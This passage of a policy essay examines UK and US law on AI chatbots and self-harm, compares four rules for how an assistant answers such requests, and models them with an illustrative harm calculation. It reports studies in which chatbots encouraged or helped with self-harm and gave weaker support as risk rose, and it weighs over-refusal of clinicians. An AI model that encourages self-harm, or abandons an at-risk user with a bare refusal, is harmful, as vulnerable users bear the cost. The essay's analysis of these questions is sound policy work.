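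Parliament gave ministers the power to close this gap at the end of April 2026, through the Crime and Policing Act. Stephenson Harwood notes that the power applies to any internet service capable of producing AI-generated content. On 8 December the government opened a consultation on how to use it. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to put regulations before Parliament later that year. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reports that ministers are consulting only on how to close the gap, and that they propose a new category of AI services for Ofcom to oversee. The consultation also covers tools that act on a user's behalf, which could include assistants that buy things or send messages.

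According to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, providers would need to assess and reduce the risk that their service generates illegal material. Ofcom could fine a company that failed to do so up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was greater.

It is less clear what would count as illegal. Stephenson Harwood describes material that encourages people to harm themselves as dangerous but not illegal, while the government lists content that encourages suicide and self-harm as illegal. The government's description fits the criminal offences better, but those offences require intent. Under section 192 of the Online Safety Act, a provider judging content generated by a bot must consider the state of mind of whoever may be assumed to control the bot. If the provider controls the assistant and did not want it to give information about methods, that information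 might not meet the test, however dangerous it was. The regulations will need to address this if they are to cover unintended replies, the most common kind of failure.

The Act's existing duties to protect children avoid the problem because they apply to content that encourages suicide or gives instructions for it, regardless of intent. In April, ministers also gained a power under the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 to restrict children's access to particular services or features. Such restrictions could keep a 15-year-old from helpful conversations as well as harmful ones.

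### From a ban on assisting towards a duty to act

The laws and proposals differ in whether they forbid a kind of output, require some support for the user, or do both.

| Law or proposal | Forbids an output | Requires a supportive step |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Yes, through a protocol to prevent suicide and self-harm content | Yes, referral to a crisis service |
| New York, companion law | No | Yes, detection and referral |
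| Texas | Bans systems meant to encourage self-harm | No |
| Illinois and Nevada | Restrict AI therapy | No |
| UK, existing Act and proposals | Yes, by requiring services to reduce illegal content | None announced for chatbots |

California and New York have given chatbot operators a duty to act as soon as a user expresses suicidal thoughts, without any of the special circumstances that English criminal law requires. An operator can break these laws even if nobody dies, so the state does not have to prove that help would have saved a life, which the prosecution failed to prove in *Broughton*.

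But the duty is minimal. A bare refusal with a crisis-line number provides the referral that both states require, and neither law clearly requires an assistant to ask about the user's safety or keep talking. California's annual reports will show how many referrals operators made, but not whether anyone called.

American courts might eventually require more. If a judge accepts that failing to respond to a known danger is a product defect, the duty to respond would come from supplying the product, and a jury could consider whether giving a phone number was enough. So far, only the families have made this argument, in their pleadings.

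The British proposals are still mainly about preventing harmful output. Unless ministers add to them, a provider could comply by training its assistant to refuse and end the conversation. The consultation asks what services should have to do, so charities and clinicians can still argue that a chatbot should also have to support the person it refuses.

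## Which rule should an assistant follow when asked about self-harm?

Current and proposed laws leave providers a good deal of freedom over how an assistant replies to someone who asks about self-harm. A provider therefore has to choose a rule, and the cases and arguments so far suggest four:

1. *Never assist.* The assistant gives nobody method information or any other help with suicide or self-harm, whatever their reason for asking. It has no duty to do anything more.
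2. *Known intent.* The assistant withholds such help only if the user has disclosed an intention to die or to injure themselves, or if it has learned of one in some other way.
3. *Withhold and support.* The assistant withholds such help from anyone who might be at risk. If there is any sign of danger, it also asks about safety, stays in the conversation and points to help.
4. *Least expected harm.* For each kind of request and setting, the provider estimates how much harm each possible reply would do among everyone likely to ask. It then trains the assistant to give the reply that does the least.

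Only half of the never-assist rule comes from *Pretty*, since the House of Lords did not consider whether declining is enough.

The known-intent rule also simplifies its source, *Able*, in which guilt depended on what the supplier intended, not on what they knew about a particular reader. The rule is closer to what the Voluntary Euthanasia Society wanted. Woolf refused its lawyers' request to declare that supplying factual information was no offence if the supplier did not know that the recipient currently intended suicide.

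The "withhold and support" rule draws on *Instan* and *Evans*, where people who had taken on someone's care, or contributed to the danger that person was in, had to get help. The "least expected harm" rule isn't based on a case, but it suits a provider that has to decide in advance for everyone who asks.

*Brown* limits how far any of these four rules can rely on the user's consent. In the House of Lords, Lord Templeman quoted a Victorian judge's remark in a prize-fight case that a man may give up his own right to sue but "cannot compromise the public interests". Likewise, a user's consent may weaken any later complaint they make, but it does not settle what the assistant may do.

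### Six requests

| Request | Never assist | Known intent | Withhold and support | Least expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A student wants suicide statistics for an essay | Answer | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| A clinician asks which doses of a medicine are toxic | Refuse | Answer | Withhold the figures and suggest a professional source | Answer in a hospital's own product, withhold on a public assistant |
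| A user says they want to die, then asks the same question about doses | Refuse, with no duty to do more | Refuse, with no duty to do more | Withhold, ask about safety, stay and point to help | Same as withhold and support |
| Someone asks how to care for a wound they inflicted on themselves | May answer | May answer | Answer, and ask whether they are safe | Same as withhold and support |
| A terminally ill adult asks about lawful assisted dying | May explain the law | May explain the law | Explain the law, and ask how they are coping | Same as withhold and support |
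| A user discloses an intention to die, then tells the assistant to order something for that purpose | Do not order it | Do not order it | Do not order it, and support the user | Same as withhold and support |

The student's request is easy, because national statistics don't help anyone to die. The rules disagree most about the clinician. A nurse may need to know quickly whether a patient has taken a dangerous amount of a medicine. Under the never-assist rule, the assistant refuses to give her the dose figures, because they could help somebody else to die. Under the known-intent rule, it gives them to her and to anyone else who claims to be a nurse. A public assistant can't check that claim, but a real nurse can usually ask a colleague or a poisons service, so withholding the figures delays her a little. A hospital that deploys an assistant for its own staff has much less reason to withhold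 the figures, because it already knows who the users are.

Advice on caring for a wound does not assist self-harm, because the injury has already happened and the advice is meant to heal it. All four rules therefore permit an answer, but "never assist" and "known intent" do not require one. Saltz and Leibowicz report that, by some counts, more than half of people with mental-health conditions never seek treatment, so this question may be the closest the user has come to asking for care. Refusing to answer could leave the wound to become infected, and might discourage the user from mentioning self-harm again. The reply should explain how to look after the wound and when to see a doctor, but not how to injure oneself more safely.

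England has no lawful procedure for the terminally ill adult who asks about assisted dying. Pylas (2026), in *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying*, reports that supporters of September's bill had hoped to end the practice of dying people travelling to countries such as Switzerland. An assistant may describe the law in those countries. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Policy for Prosecutors in Respect of Cases of Encouraging or Assisting Suicide* (2010) makes clear that the offence covers anyone who helps from England or Wales, even if the death takes place abroad. The assistant should mention this too, since it matters to a husband who is thinking of booking the flights.

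Medical colleges, including the Royal College of Psychiatrists, thought the bill left too many questions open about protecting people with mental illness. Someone who is dying can also have treatable depression, so the assistant has reason to ask the terminally ill user how they are coping, but not to treat a question about the law as an emergency. None of the rules would let the assistant explain a method.

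All four rules stop the order, but the never-assist rule seems to conflict with itself if the user scheduled the order before disclosing their intention. "Never assist" requires the assistant to cancel the order, while "otherwise do nothing" seems to require leaving it alone.

### An illustrative calculation

To apply the least-expected-harm rule, a provider needs numbers that nobody has measured. The calculation below is illustrative and uses invented figures, except for one share that OpenAI has estimated. It concerns a request for method information and has five quantities:

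- *p* is the share of people asking who are at risk.
- *h* is the added chance that an answer leads one of those people to serious harm.
- *r* is the added chance that a bare refusal does so, for example by making the person feel more alone.
- *L* is the size of that harm.
- *u* is the cost to each of the other people asking of not being told.

The expected harm for each person who asks is then as follows.

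| Reply | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| Answering | *phL* |
| Bare refusal | *prL* + (1 − *p*)*u* |
| Supportive withholding | (1 − *p*)*u* |

The last row assumes that support removes the added risk *r*. On that assumption, supportive withholding does less harm than bare refusal if some of the people asking are at risk and refusal can hurt them. When *p* is greater than *u* ÷ (*u* + *hL*), it also does less harm than answering.

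Suppose *u* is 1, so the unit of harm is one person going without an answer. Let *L* be 10,000, *h* be 1% and *r* be 0.5%. Supportive withholding then does less harm than answering once *p* exceeds about 1%, while bare refusal does so only once *p* exceeds about 2%.

| What the assistant knows | *p* | Answering | Bare refusal | Supportive withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.15% | 0.15 | 1.07 | 1.00 |
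| The user has mentioned trouble that might mean something | 1.5% | 1.50 | 1.74 | 0.99 |
| An automated detector has flagged the conversation | 12% | 12.00 | 6.88 | 0.88 |
| The user has said they want to die | 80% | 80.00 | 40.20 | 0.20 |

The user asks for the same information in every row, but answering does the least harm in the top row and the most in the bottom two. OpenAI similarly trains ChatGPT to interpret a request in light of earlier signs of distress.

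In the second row, answering is better than refusing without offering support, but worse than refusing and offering support. A provider therefore has a reason to give out the information if its assistant can only refuse, but loses that reason if the assistant can also offer support. So the quality of the support affects whether the assistant should withhold the information, as well as how it should do so.

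### How many people are at risk

The 0.15% in the top row is OpenAI's October 2025 estimate of the share of weekly users who show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. By February 2026, more than 900 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the 0.15% share had not changed, it would amount to about 1.35 million people a week.

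This is a share of all users. The people who ask for method information are a much smaller group, and a higher proportion of them must be at risk. Nobody has published that proportion, but it could easily exceed 1% even among people who have disclosed nothing. The top row is therefore a poor guide to such requests, and on these figures a public assistant should probably withhold method information by default.

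The 12% in the third row is based on a hypothetical detector that catches 90% of users who are at risk and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, 1,500 are at risk and the detector flags 1,350 of them. It also flags 9,985 of the other 998,500, so only about 12% of the people it flags are at risk, even though it seems accurate. OpenAI similarly compares its detection to a medical test for a rare disease, which may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

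A 12% chance is more than enough to justify supportive withholding, because someone flagged by mistake loses only an answer. The probability *p* would have to be much higher to justify sending the police to all 11,335 people, because a mistaken visit harms an innocent person far more than a missing answer does.

The results also depend heavily on the other figures. Setting *L* at 10,000 treats one serious harm as equal to 10,000 people going without an answer, and many people would set it much higher for a death. If *L* is 100,000, the threshold falls to about 0.1%, and withholding does less harm than answering even in the top row. For a nurse with a patient waiting and nobody else to ask, *u* might be 100 instead of 1, which raises the threshold to 50% with the original *L*. For the student's statistics, *h* is practically zero, so answering is best however many of the people asking are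 at risk.

The formulas don't suit the question about a wound, because they count the harm of withholding information only for people who are not at risk. The person who needs advice about the wound is at risk, so a provider that applied the formulas mechanically would leave out the main harm of refusing.

### When support is poor

If we assume that support removes *r*, supportive withholding is better than bare refusal by definition. We can drop this assumption by adding a quantity *s*, the chance of serious harm that a supportive reply leaves or creates. The expected harm of supportive withholding is then *psL* + (1 − *p*)*u*, which is still less than that of bare refusal if *s* is smaller than *r*. But if an assistant's support were bad enough for *s* to exceed *r*, the user would be better off with the phone number alone.

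A chatbot can stay in a conversation about self-harm and make it worse. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined 69 messages in which people had expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm to chatbots. The chatbots acknowledged the person's painful feelings in 66.2% of cases, discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4%, and encouraged self-harm or helped with it in 9.9%. These figures come from a small number of messages in research on delusional conversations, so they probably don't describe ordinary use.

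Support may also fail when users need it most. The more risk factors users disclosed, the less likely the model that Judd and colleagues tested was to invite them to keep talking. In terms of the calculation, its replies moved towards bare refusal as *p* rose.

One remedy is to tell the model what support consists of. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models social-media posts about suicide and self-harm. They varied whether they told the model that the post concerned suicide or self-harm, and whether they gave it a protocol that clinicians had helped write. Telling models the topic made them more willing to engage but did not reliably make their replies safer. The protocol made replies safer and reduced refusals.

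The protocol has three levels. At the highest, the model focuses on immediate safety, crisis services and people the user trusts. At the middle level, it acknowledges the user's feelings, asks directly about safety and encourages them to seek support. At the lowest, it responds with empathy and does not treat the conversation as a crisis.

Goel and colleagues used another language model to judge the replies and did not measure what happened to anyone who read one, so their results cannot give us a value for *s*. But the results count against the known-intent rule, under which recognising the danger is all that matters, because a model can recognise that someone is suicidal and still reply badly. They also suggest that a provider which adopts withhold and support should write down what the assistant should do at each level of concern, and test those instructions.

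Experts don't fully agree on what a good reply is. Clinicians who judged for OpenAI whether replies in sensitive conversations were desirable agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

### Objections to the four rules

The never-assist rule is predictable. A user cannot argue the assistant out of it and has no reason to lie about why they are asking. But a provider following it would count any reply without method information as a success, even one that abandoned the user. A provider can keep the firm ban, which is the rule's main advantage, while adding support.

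Under the known-intent rule, the assistant takes adults at their word. Most of them are telling the truth, and the rule serves novelists and nurses well. But the assistant refuses a person who admits to wanting to die and gives the information to someone in the same state who hides it. Saltz and Leibowicz mention the writer Django Ellenhorn, who has described giving a chatbot a false and innocent explanation for his question while he was suicidal. Under withhold and support, a user who is honest also loses the answer, but gets support in return. If a public assistant withholds method information from everyone, users gain nothing by lying.

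The withhold-and-support rule can be criticised as paternalistic. An adult who has thought about their death for years may feel insulted if they ask a plain question and are asked about their safety in return. This criticism is strongest for someone like Diane Pretty. Withholding is a mild form of paternalism, because the user is free to look elsewhere and the assistant never had a duty to supply the information. Repeatedly asking about the user's safety is harder to defend. If the user says they would prefer not to discuss it, and there is no sign of immediate danger, the assistant should accept that and remain available.

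Users might also confide in a supportive assistant instead of other people. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes how Sophie Rottenberg, who died at 29, confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. We cannot know whether she would have told one of them without the chatbot. Still, even a kind conversation is poor support if it only makes the secret easier to keep. If a user has told only the assistant, it should encourage them to tell someone else, for instance by offering to help write a message to a friend.

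Misjudged risk is a problem for every rule except "never assist", which ignores risk. Clinicians misjudge it too. Saltz and Leibowicz note that a person may self-harm soon after a clinician rates them as low-risk, while someone labelled high-risk may no longer be in distress and may suffer in institutional care because of the label. They add that a person can move towards a crisis and back within a single conversation.

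Withhold and support works fairly well despite such mistakes because those in one direction do little harm. A novelist whom the assistant wrongly suspects has to answer an unnecessary question and do some research elsewhere. Providers can also make these mistakes rare when requests are plainly harmless. In tests that Anthropic published in December 2025, its newest models refused at most 0.075% of harmless requests about suicide and self-harm. They responded appropriately to about 99% of single messages that showed clear risk. They did worse in longer conversations, where Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios and Sonnet 4.5 in 78%, so mistakes in the more dangerous direction were still fairly common.

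An assistant should also base its judgement of a user on recent evidence. In deciding whether to prosecute someone for assisting a suicide, the Crown Prosecution Service gives weight to the victim's settled decision or the helper's compassion only if the evidence is close enough in time to the help. By analogy, a disclosure from last year should not make an assistant permanently suspicious of a user, and a user's assurance that they are fine may be weak evidence three hours later.

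The rule of least expected harm faces two serious objections. Since nobody has measured *h* or *r*, a company that wanted fewer refusals could choose a small *h* and present the result as science. The rule also lets many small inconveniences outweigh a few disasters. In the top row of the table, answering comes out best because it spares 998,500 of every million people asking a minor inconvenience. The other 1,500 are at risk, and 15 of them come to serious harm because of the answer. Many people would reject that trade, and a provider that made it would have to justify it to the families of those harmed.

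The calculation is also paternalistic. It counts Mrs Pretty's death as a harm of size *L*, though she would have called it a release. A provider could use a smaller *L* for people with a settled wish to die, but an assistant cannot tell who they are, and *Brown* is a reason not to reduce *L* to zero on the user's word alone.

These objections are strongest against a model that does the calculation itself during a conversation, where a user could persuade it to lower its estimate of *p*. A provider can do the calculation in advance, with clinicians checking the estimates, to decide which requests are dangerous enough to withhold from the public and which settings deserve an exception. It should then train the assistant to follow the withhold-and-support rule, and limit any exception for clinicians to products where someone has verified who is asking.
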